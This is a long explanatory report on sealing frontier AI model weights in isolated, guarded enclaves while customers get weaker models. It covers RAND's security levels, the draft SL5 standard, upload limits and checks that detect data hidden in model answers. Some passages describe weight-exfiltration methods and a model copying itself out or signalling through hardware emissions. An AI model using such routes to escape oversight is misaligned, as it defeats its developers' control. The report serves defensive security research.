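# Keeping the most capable AI model in a sealed enclave while selling smaller models

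## What is being proposed, and what it is meant to prevent

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers. The company that trained it normally loads that file onto servers in several data centres and sells the model's answers over the internet. Some security planners want companies to keep the file for their strongest model at one or a few heavily guarded sites, use the model there for their own work, and sell customers a weaker one. The main aim is to prevent theft of the file, above all by the intelligence services of a powerful state.

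### Weights, and what a thief gains from them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights little by little until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone building equivalent weights from scratch needs that money, the data and the training methods. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning the structure the numbers fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

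Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in a question and produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens. Both figures are from 2024 and out of date, but the model file is worth stealing because training a model costs so much more than running it.

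Stealing the model file gives a thief more freedom than paying for access would. The developer sees a paying customer's questions and can refuse some of them, limit how many the customer asks, or close the account, but it can do none of this to someone who has the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that restrains a legitimate developer. Some safeguards are copied with the file because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, they often reside in the weights, but the holder can retrain the weights until the model stops refusing. A rival developer could also study the weights, which can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, according to a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,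 2026).

The theft of a model also can't be undone. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't disable a file on someone else's disk or find out how many copies exist. In 2023, for example, Meta let researchers download the weights of its language model LLaMA 1 on request. Within a couple of weeks someone had put the file on a public file-sharing network, where anyone could get it, as the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish recounted on the podcast AXRP in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024). This was a leak from a group Meta had trusted with the file, not a real test of anyone's defences.

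No case of outright theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But thefts may have gone unreported. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Three meanings of "copy"

People who argue about how many copies of a model should exist are often counting different things. A copy can be a file stored on a disk, or a replica, which is the model loaded into chip memory and answering questions. A file of several terabytes is too big for one chip, so each replica is spread across a group of chips, and a busy service runs many replicas at once. People sometimes also use "copy" to mean a site, which is a building that holds stored files, replicas or both.

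In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2, whose weights take up about three terabytes. Using an insider's credentials, they copy about 4 per cent of the weights from each of some 25 servers running the model. They copy slowly enough from each server to avoid an obvious spike in traffic, yet have the whole file in under two hours. The story proves nothing about real data centres, but it shows that each running copy of a model is one more place from which someone can read the weights.

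The planners mainly want to limit the number of sites. One guarded building could hold thousands of copies of the model and still be a single location to defend. Keeping the weights in few places is fairly ordinary security advice. RAND recommends confining them to a limited number of monitored systems even at the second-lowest of its five security levels, since one poorly protected copy can undo the protection of all the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same advice for a different reason. An inspector who wants to monitor every use of a model has to know where every copy is, which is only realistic if the weights stay in, say, the data centre that trained the model and a few others.

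### How strong a seal

Most of the discussion uses RAND's 2024 scale to specify what "heavily guarded" means. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker each should stop. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

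| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders bring fewer resources but already have access | Up to $1 million |
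| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, with state backing | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state backing | Up to $1 billion |

The last step is the largest, because the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold. The attack also changes from a kind that a leading state can mount more than a hundred times a year to one of the few operations it cares about most. Such an operation can include bribery, extortion, planted employees, tampered hardware and physical break-ins as well as hacking.

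RAND claims less for its security levels as the attackers get stronger. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers (at SL2 and SL4, most of them), while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. Meeting SL5 would therefore support a defensible claim of security, but would not guarantee it. The experts behind the scale also disagreed about whether SL5 makes sense as a target. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

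Nobody had reached SL5 when RAND published its study, which concluded that achieving it was "currently not possible." Sella Nevo, the study's first author, has since written in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both fully use frontier AI systems (those at or near the limit of what AI can do) and defend them against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Protecting a model while it is in use is much harder than protecting one that is locked away and never used.

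### The proposal

Selling the model makes that difficulty worse. Customers expect a service that is always online, and RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark calls for storing weights on a network with no outside connection "except for production use", meaning the replicas that serve customers. RAND left that gap to future research.

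A sealed enclave keeps the developer's strongest model off the servers that customers use. The developer holds the weights at very few sites, on a network cut off from the internet, in buildings designed to withstand spies as well as hackers, and with strict physical limits on how much data can leave. Its staff, and AI systems working under them, use the model there for research, coding and training successor models. Customers get a weaker model that runs on commercial servers with ordinary security, so a foreign state that broke into those servers would get only the weaker model.

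*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed blueprint so far for the sealed enclave. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. Its innermost zones, the Weight Enclaves, contain the only systems with direct access to protected weights. The surrounding network supports training and internal deployment, which is the developer's use of its own model for its own work. The draft is written with a company close to fully automating AI research in mind. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage a frontier model is worth more to the company for the research it does internally than for sales, so a network that customers cannot reach costs less than it would today. Much of the case for the enclave depends on this prediction about the economics of AI companies.

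The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It does not ask anyone to seal a model now. Nevo also speaks of creating an option, but he doubts private companies will build such a data centre without help and proposes government-owned sites run jointly with industry.

The main threat is theft by states, but the proposal also covers models that try to copy themselves out of the company's control. It treats such a model as a kind of insider. The drafters expect defences against spies to cover much of this threat, although this first version contains no measures aimed specifically at it.

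Sealing the weights in an enclave protects them much better than it protects the know-how behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe training techniques that can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, so protecting them means restricting people far more than files. A state that learned the techniques would still need the chips, data and engineers to use them. Stealing the weights would spare it most of that work, which is why the planners begin by securing the weights.

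### Withholding, gating and sealing

News reports tend to describe any model the public cannot use as "locked away", which can refer to three separate decisions. A developer withholds a model when it uses the model itself but does not offer it to the general public. It gates a model when it lets only approved outsiders send queries, wherever the weights are stored. It seals a model when it confines the weights to an isolated, guarded site from which little data can leave. Withholding and gating determine who may use the model, while sealing determines where the weights are stored and how hard they would be to remove.

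The four cases below are invented, and show that a developer can do any one of these without the other two.

| Invented case | Withheld? | Gated? | Sealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at a company write code with its newest model, which runs on ordinary internet-connected servers. No outsider can query it. | Yes | No | No |
| A company sells its model to any adult who passes an identity check, and runs it in rented data centres on three continents. | No | Yes | No |
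| A company lets anyone query its model, but keeps every replica in one guarded building whose outgoing line is too slow to carry off the weights in any useful time. | No | No | Yes |
| A company keeps its model in a guarded building for its own research, and lets a dozen approved government scientists query it there. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agent-2, the stolen model in *AI 2027*, belongs in the first row. Its fictional developer does not release it and lets only a small circle know what it can do, but withholding it does not prevent the theft, because the weights stay on servers that a corrupt or careless administrator can reach.

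Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* raises something close to the third row as a serious possibility. Because model weights are vastly larger than text answers, a cap on outgoing data might let a company keep serving customers while making it impractical to smuggle out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would not accept this weaker seal as SL5, because their network allows no outside connections.

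OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a recent example of gating. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Sol, then its most powerful model, to about 20 partners whom the US government had approved by name. This restricted who could query Sol, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI guarded the model's weights.

The enclave proposal needs withholding and sealing together. Gating is optional: a developer could admit some approved outsiders or none.

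### What customers would get instead

A developer that seals its best model still needs something to sell. It could sell a distilled model, usually smaller and cheaper to run, which it trains on the strongest model's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. It could also sell an older model, perhaps last year's best, whose weights are already on commercial servers. Both count as derivatives here because they are separate models with their own weights, offered in place of the strongest one. The developer can sell either without moving the sealed weights off-site.

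The third candidate is the strongest model, to which the developer adds filters that refuse dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model. Other requests go through as usual. OpenAI built GPT-5.6 along these lines. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a fast classifier scans every conversation for material related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In Sol and the mid-tier model, Terra, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause it mid-answer.

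Filters like these may do a lot to stop customers from misusing the model, but they do not protect its weights from theft. The full model still has to run behind the filters to answer the requests they allow, so the strongest weights sit on the public serving fleet, with a replica in every group of chips that handles customers' questions. An intruder who copies the weights from there can run the model without the filters.

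## The case for sealing the strongest model

Most of the case for a sealed enclave comes from RAND, the SL5 Task Force that drafted the standard, and researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. None of them lays out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The most capable states will try to steal the weights of frontier models.
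2. No developer can defend a large internet service against those states.
3. A developer might be able to defend a small, isolated site.
4. Something weaker than the strongest model can serve most customers.
5. The strongest model should therefore sit in the isolated site, and customers should get the weaker one.

Claims 1 to 4 are empirical, but the evidence for them is uneven, and claim 4 is largely a forecast. Claim 5 also depends on a judgement about how much a company should give up to keep a model away from a foreign state.

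### Will states try to steal the weights?

China and Russia have a motive to steal a frontier model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) notes that both have called AI critical to their competitiveness, and it puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. American export controls also aim to keep the necessary chips out of both countries. Stealing a finished model would spare them most of that expense and the need for many of those chips.

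States also have the means to steal a model. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney list recent Chinese operations that broke into Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecoms companies.

Known attempts to steal the weights themselves are much harder to find. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned how its researchers design models, but had no known ties to a foreign government. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Neither case involved a reported theft of weights. RAND warns against taking comfort from a record like this, because most state-backed intruders stay hidden for years. The warning is fair, but the support for claim 1 is still evidence of motive and means, not known thefts of weights.

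The motive for theft might also weaken, since a country whose own models are nearly as good has less to gain from stealing another's. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-leader, argues that sabotage would then become the bigger danger. If two countries have equally good models just as AI begins to automate AI research, each has a strong reason to damage the other's, and the victim might not recover in time to catch up. This is a good argument for heavy security but a weaker one for putting everything in one place, because a saboteur who got in could do the most harm there.

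### Can a developer defend an online service?

RAND thought in 2024 that ordinary commercial tools could not keep a capable state out of an online system. Every server, software package and administrator's account gives an attacker another possible way in. The most capable states also stockpile software flaws that the makers don't know about, so prompt updates are not enough. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that anyone who keeps searching enough exposed software for flaws will eventually find a way in.

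RAND advises keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems for the same reason, and calls this "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". A company cannot log who accesses the weights, or reduce the number of people who can, until it knows where every copy is. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought so small a group was unnecessary or unworkable.

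Centralising copies is a much milder step than building an enclave. A company could follow RAND's advice and still serve the public from a few well-run commercial data centres. The stronger conclusion, that the best model should come off the internet, depends on RAND's judgement about state attackers. RAND based that judgement on interviews and a review of past attacks, and limited it to the tools of the time. RAND also called for research into new hardware that would let a company serve customers at SL5. If somebody builds that hardware, claim 2 could stop being true.

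For now, companies seem well short of that standard. Outsiders cannot tell exactly what level each one has reached, although Delaney and Acharya report that Google has described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put them at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal gangs and rogue employees but not states. The essay also describes a lapse in April 2026, when outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected partners. Gaining access to a model falls far short of copying its weights, but a state would presumably have tried harder than these outsiders did.

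### Would an isolated site do better?

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was impossible for the time being. But its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that developers could build SL5 sites for running trained models today, using proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proof to check the most important components.

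The security makes such a site less useful, because it has limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits rule out many other uses. This supports claim 2 as well as claim 3, because the design lacks much of what a mass-market service needs.

RAND's proposal gives less support to the enclave the Task Force has in mind. RAND's site would run finished models, whereas the Task Force wants researchers and AI systems to train new ones behind the seal, and fixed software would constantly get in their way. The site is also still a design. RAND recommends detailed engineering and a prototype as the next step, so nobody yet knows how the site would fare against a real attack.

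Cutting the enclave's outside connection would not rule out a breach. RAND's 2024 list of attack methods includes ways into networks with no such connection. Its examples of well-funded organisations that still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. Thiergart does not expect any site to contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but she thinks strong containment would allow time to find something better.

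Proponents doubt that companies could build and run such a site alone. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and argues that companies underinvest because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, while a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Companies also lack some of a government's powers. A company can interview applicants and call their referees, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5. It would also struggle to learn that a foreign agency has begun to target it. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to gather such warnings, share them with cleared employees and test the defences every quarter with mock attacks, including physical break-ins. The draft standard borrows the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but puts the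 company's own security chief or site manager in charge of accrediting the building. Existing government procedures would not fit neatly, according to Thiergart, because American security clearances take too long and AI companies depend on foreign staff whom they cannot replace.

### Why start with unreleased models?

Covino and Delaney write that "the real risk to U.S. national interests" is the theft of unreleased models. Acharya and Delaney note in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before the public gets them. A thief who waits for the release gets a model that is already months old. Acharya and Delaney conclude that a country hoping to move from close follower to leader would have to steal models "hot off the GPU racks", meaning straight from the chips that trained them.

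The strongest model is also the cheapest one to seal first. It brings in no sales before its release, so isolating it until then costs the company little revenue, though it may slow the engineers who test and use it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that internal models are often more dangerous than the versions on sale. Some lack the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests. Researchers build others to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, or make models as dangerous as possible to see what an attacker could get out of them. The essay proposes "differential security", in which a company would list its internal models, identify those that pose more risk than its best public one, and guard them more heavily. It could then use what it learned to tighten security across the company.

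The essay's plan is more modest than the sealed enclave. It calls for protection against at least the standard operations of leading state agencies, which corresponds to SL4, and doesn't require a separate site. The company could also release each model later, which would put the weights on commercial servers. A company needs a further reason to keep its strongest model sealed permanently instead of selling it.

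### Why would a company sell something weaker?

The Task Force's reason is that it expects the best model to be worth more to the company as a researcher than as a product once AI research is nearly automated. Thiergart and colleagues support this forecast by citing OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Delaney and Acharya add that a company selling a model that can speed up AI research gives its rivals the same advantage.

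On this view, a company would have reason to withhold its best model even if customers were unhappy with the weaker one, as long as the research it could do instead was worth more to it than their business. That depends on how much research the company can do inside the enclave and how much customers would pay for the best model, and neither OpenAI's forecast nor Anthropic's settles those questions. The competitive motive explains why a company might withhold a model, but it gives the company no reason to accept the inconvenience of sealing it.

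The Task Force aims to make SL5 available in 2028 or 2029, and its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months for a company to switch to it. A company could move that fast only if it had already done the slow work, so the first draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and the organisation itself. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly argues that designing security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

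Even on the Task Force's own dates, the seal could come too late. If OpenAI has its automated researchers in 2028 and the secure sites are ready in 2029, the models that most need protection will have gone a year without it. According to the web page, SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research does on the default path. No company has promised to use the option. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI are listed among the draft's contributors, with a note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

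### How *AI 2027* imagines the arrangement

*AI 2027* describes a developer that keeps its best model and sells a smaller one. The fictional company, OpenBrain, releases Agent-1 in early 2026 and Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper, late that year. In January 2027 it holds back Agent-2. OpenBrain officially cites safety, but the narrator adds that the company wants to focus on its own AI research. Chinese spies steal the model the following month.

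The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the company keeps its next model, Agent-3, in-house. In July, trailing American companies release systems nearly as capable as what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and a tenth of the price, but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

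The story's closest thing to a sealed enclave is in China, where the government moves a growing share of its AI chips to a single site at a nuclear power station, cuts off outside connections and separates the teams inside. The United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks, but these do no serious immediate damage.

The AI Futures Project offers this scenario as a prediction and says it is not a recommendation. Fiction cannot show that an enclave would work, but this story exposes a weak point in the argument. Sealing Agent-3 does not protect the weights of Agent-3-mini, which is itself extremely dangerous. After an outside tester retrains Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons, it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The government in the story believes that terrorists who got hold of the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.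 OpenBrain sells it anyway, because the model reliably refuses requests for such instructions while it runs on the company's own servers.

Claim 5 therefore depends on an assumption missing from the list, that theft of the weaker model would do tolerable harm. The harm from theft by terrorists depends on what the model can do, while the harm from theft by a rival state depends more on how far behind that state is. Covino and Delaney cited estimates in 2025 that Chinese AI trailed American AI by seven to ten months. With a gap of that size, a Chinese developer would learn little from a year-old American model but could save several months of work with a three-month-old one. If the American lead grew, the sealed model would be more valuable, but the company would also have to sell an older model before it could stop worrying about theft.

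## How a sealed enclave would be built, and why its small output matters

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard as a set of additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The design keeps nearly every machine, program and person away from the weights. It also makes the enclave's outgoing connection so slow that a thief who got past all the other defences would need years to send the weights out.

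### A network inside a network

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no outside connections. A company could still spread it over several data centres and offices (the draft mentions San Francisco), provided every location meets the full standard.

The Weight Enclaves hold the systems that train the model, run it, retrain it or examine its inner workings. All other systems reach the enclaves through a controlled connection. A researcher at an office terminal could send the model a question and read the answer, but could not open the file containing its weights.

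Each enclave must fit inside one physical facility. A company may build several in different places but may not link them directly by network. To move more data between enclaves than the outgoing limit allows, such as a complete model, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. Ordinary traffic between sites on the wider SL5 Network can travel by cable, through at least two encryption devices in a row. These must come from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

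An enclave runs only software on an approved list. Staff test each program and then attach a cryptographic signature, which the chips check before running it. The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so a researcher there could not type a few lines, look at the result and try again. The rules are looser on the wider network, where AI systems can write and run experiments that no human has fully reviewed, as long as the code stays in a confined environment with few privileges. Without that exception, an automated researcher would spend much of its time waiting for people to check its work.

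### Chips and rooms

A model is hardest to protect while it is running. The *Confidential Inference Paper* on Anthropic's website explains that the computation needs full access to the weights, the question, and the answer. The weights therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere inside the chip.

Thiergart and colleagues want the chip's hardware to protect the model's weights from everything outside the chip, including the host computer it is plugged into. The weights would arrive encrypted. The chip would decrypt them internally and re-encrypt any data before the host could read it. Data moving between chips would be encrypted too. Each chip would have to prove that it was genuine and running approved firmware before it received anything sensitive, and it might wipe its memory if someone tampered with it.

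Chips now on sale fall short of this. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of these protections, and commercial chipmakers don't try to defend against physical attacks. Engineers also need a way to prevent a series of individually approved operations from adding up to a leak. The chip's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or programmers could merge many small steps into larger ones and check those in advance. A research design from 2024 shows how a chip might work without trusting the host's processor, but turning a design into millions of working chips takes much more work. Chipmakers have to settle security features before manufacturing begins, so a company that wants particular features by 2029 has to start negotiating years earlier.

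*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related scheme from the software company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to approved machines. The scheme's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips.

The chips sit in areas called Red Zones in the draft. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous, soundproofed barrier, normally without windows. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment stops an eavesdropper from inferring the computers' activity from the electricity supply. All equipment is wired, and phones, cameras and microphones stay outside. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person.

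Inside the Weight Enclaves, the racks that run protected models also need their own shielding. The specification calls for a reduction of 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which leaves one ten-billionth of the original signal power. It sets the requirement this high because states can recover information from stray electromagnetic signals, and because an advanced model might be able to vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

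### The people inside

The draft sorts a company's jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Even someone at SenL-4 needs a custodian with them, and the company logs everything the visitor does. Two authorised people must be in the zone at all times. The most sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian.

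Employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The obligations grow with each level. Staff at SenL-3 report foreign contacts, staff at SenL-4 also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

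The two-person rules partly make up for weak vetting. A company has no access to intelligence files, so it could easily hire someone already working for a foreign agency. If every important action requires two people, that agency has to place or recruit a second one. The drafters are also unsure how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how closely a company may monitor its staff under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

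Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If it did, it would have a reason to take on the vetting too, though the companies would probably lose some freedom to hire whom they like.

### The limit on outgoing data

A determined state might still defeat the locks, the chips and the vetting, so hardware at the edge of the enclave also limits how fast data can leave. Even an intruder who controlled every computer inside could not send data out faster than that limit.

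The time a thief would need follows from a simple formula:

**T = S / B**

S is the size of the weights, B is the most data that can leave the enclave in a day, and T is the number of days a thief would need to copy out all the weights using the full daily allowance.

Suppose the model's weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). A mass-market service might need to send out 1 TB of answers a day, so any daily limit on its outgoing data would have to be at least that high, and a thief could copy out the weights in two days. An enclave that serves only the company's own researchers might need to send out only 1 gigabyte (GB) a day, a thousandth as much. With the limit set there, stealing the weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, by which time the model would probably be worth very little.

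A gigabyte a day is about 93 kilobits per second, less than twice the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. In plain text, that is roughly a billion characters a day, far more than a research staff could read. Large numbers of AIs doing research inside the enclave could produce much more than that, so the limit might constrain them long before it constrained the humans.

The delay is meant to give defenders time. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, observe that a security team may be able to stop a theft that takes days or weeks, but not one that finishes before anyone reacts. A theft that takes years may not be worth finishing. The draft therefore pairs the limit with monitoring and a response team, and relies on the limit alone only if the monitoring fails.

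By the same formula, adding enclaves would weaken the protection. If ten enclaves held the same 2 TB model and each could send out 1 GB a day, a thief with access to all of them could collect a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 200 days. This is a good reason to keep the number of sites small. The theft would also take less time if the model were smaller or the thief could compress it. Thiergart and colleagues say the limit works only while the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Otherwise, they say, a company would need different controls.

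The limit gives almost no protection to small secrets. At 1 GB a day, a one-megabyte document describing a training method could be sent out in under a minute and a half. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) gives the example of an adapter, a small file of changes that specialises a model for a particular kind of work. A 100-megabyte adapter could be sent out in 2.4 hours. The limit also does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the enclave needs the escorts and the two-person rules as well.

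A company can keep its outgoing traffic small by putting the systems that exchange the most data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can delete the reasoning a model produces before its final answer, or send researchers a summary of many results instead of the results themselves. The draft also suggests sending out "high-level experiment plans to be implemented by less capable models" on the wider SL5 Network. The strongest model might design an experiment in a page or two, and weaker models outside the enclave would write the code, run it and deal with the errors.

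This arrangement resembles the commercial half of the proposal, except that the weaker models work for the company's own researchers and are still cut off from the internet. It would save a lot of bandwidth if good research depends mainly on good plans. It would save less if the strongest model has to see detailed results and keep correcting the weaker ones, although data going into the enclave doesn't count against the limit on outgoing data.

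### Could customers share the narrow exit?

The worked example's figure of 2,000 days assumes that no output goes to customers. Since 2024, a few researchers have tried to find out how far a company could tighten the output limit while still selling the model.

Rinberg traces the idea to Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the 2024 Redwood Research essay on upload limits. Customers' answers have to fit within the limit, so Greenblatt suggested compressing them and then lowering the limit, because text compresses much more than weights do. Anthropic has since made upload limits part of its defences.

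Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB in size, so a limit alone would delay a thief by roughly one day. The estimate of daily text starts from a trillion tokens a day on the service OpenRouter, at two bytes each, but wrongly converts this to 500 GB instead of 2 TB. With the correction, the same reasoning gives OpenAI about 4 TB a day and reduces the delay to six hours. A reader's reply to the post puts both the daily output of a data centre and the size of a model between 1 and 10 TB, which implies a delay of between a couple of hours and ten days. These are all guesses from outside the companies, but on any of them, a limit would only briefly delay theft from a mass-market service.

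An intruder who used the whole output allowance to steal data would be noticed, because customers would stop getting answers. The intruder is more likely to hide stolen data inside answers that look normal, which would be slower but might go on for much longer.

#### Checking the answers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect this hidden traffic, which relies on a model's output being nearly repeatable. A model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who runs the same model on the same question with the same seed should get almost the same answer. The company logs the questions, answers and seeds, and a separate server recomputes a random sample of the answers. If an intruder has altered an answer to carry hidden data, some of its tokens will look wrong.

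Honest answers don't match perfectly either, because small rounding differences in the hardware sometimes change which token the model picks. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers could diverge. At about 95 per cent of points, there was only one continuation. When they ran a Llama model on their own machines, the figure was 99.8 per cent. The checking server therefore estimates how likely each token is to have come from ordinary rounding differences, and flags those that are too unlikely.

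The method was tested on four openly available models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B, an intruder who stayed undetected could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information to carry stolen data. That would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB a day of outgoing traffic would take over 200 days instead of one. The 0.5 per cent figure is an upper bound that assumes the intruder makes the best possible use of every token the checker accepts, so a real thief would probably do worse.

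Checking also takes fairly little compute. The server can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it one token at a time, and it needs to check only a sample of messages. If an intruder has altered 1 per cent of messages, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one altered message.

The false alarm rate is harder to judge, because the paper gives it as under 1 per cent in one place and under 0.01 per cent in another. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the first figure means up to ten wrongly flagged tokens per answer. The second means up to one in every ten answers, which a security team could handle much more easily.

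The method also works only if the logs are complete, the intruder can't predict which answers the server will check, and no data leaks by another route, such as the timing of replies. Above all, the checking server must not be compromised. An intruder who can take over the machines that serve customers might take over that one too. The researchers suggest isolating it almost completely, which is feasible because it doesn't need to be fast. They present the work mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4, with SL5 further off.

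#### Shrinking the answers

Compressing the answers would let the company set a tighter limit on output, which would help even if the checking server failed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far answers could be compressed. Language models predict text, so if the company puts the same small model at both ends of the line, the sender can use very little data for the tokens that model expects and more for those it doesn't. The copy at the other end makes the same predictions and rebuilds the answer exactly.

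On real chat conversations, this compressed the text to 18 per cent of its original size. Small adapters trained for particular topics reduced it to 9 per cent. The researchers then allowed the wording to change. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus, the large model in their tests, to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible, and then compressed the result to about 3 per cent.

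The paper's most extreme method sends no text. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected site, because a copy of Haiku inside can generate the same questions. The table applies the formula to each method for a 1 TB model whose customers need 1 TB of uncompressed text a day.

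| What leaves the site | Share of original size | Days to copy out the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed text | 100% | 1 |
| Exact text, compressed with a general small model | 18% | 5.6 |
| Exact text, compressed with topic adapters | 9% | 11 |
| Shortened rewrites, compressed | About 3% | About 33 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 250 to about 1,700 |

Rinberg's post rounds these more cautiously, to 5, 10, 20 and 250 days. The rows come from different kinds of text, so the comparison between methods is only rough.

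The evidence for the last row is much weaker than for the rest. On problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus could solve, Opus's ten answers let Haiku correct between 23 and 72 per cent on the easier tests and between 7 and 38 per cent on the harder ones. But most of the improvement seems to have come from Haiku checking its own work. When Haiku answered its own questions without Opus, it corrected 19 per cent of the school-level word problems, against 23 per cent with Opus's help. The 72 per cent comes from only 12 number-theory problems, of which Haiku alone corrected 67 per cent. On competition maths, Haiku did slightly better without Opus.

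Opus also had the correct solution while it answered Haiku's questions. It would not have one for a real customer's question, so these results probably overstate how well the method works. Rinberg's post says the scheme is not ready for production, and the 250-day figure assumes that it works every time.

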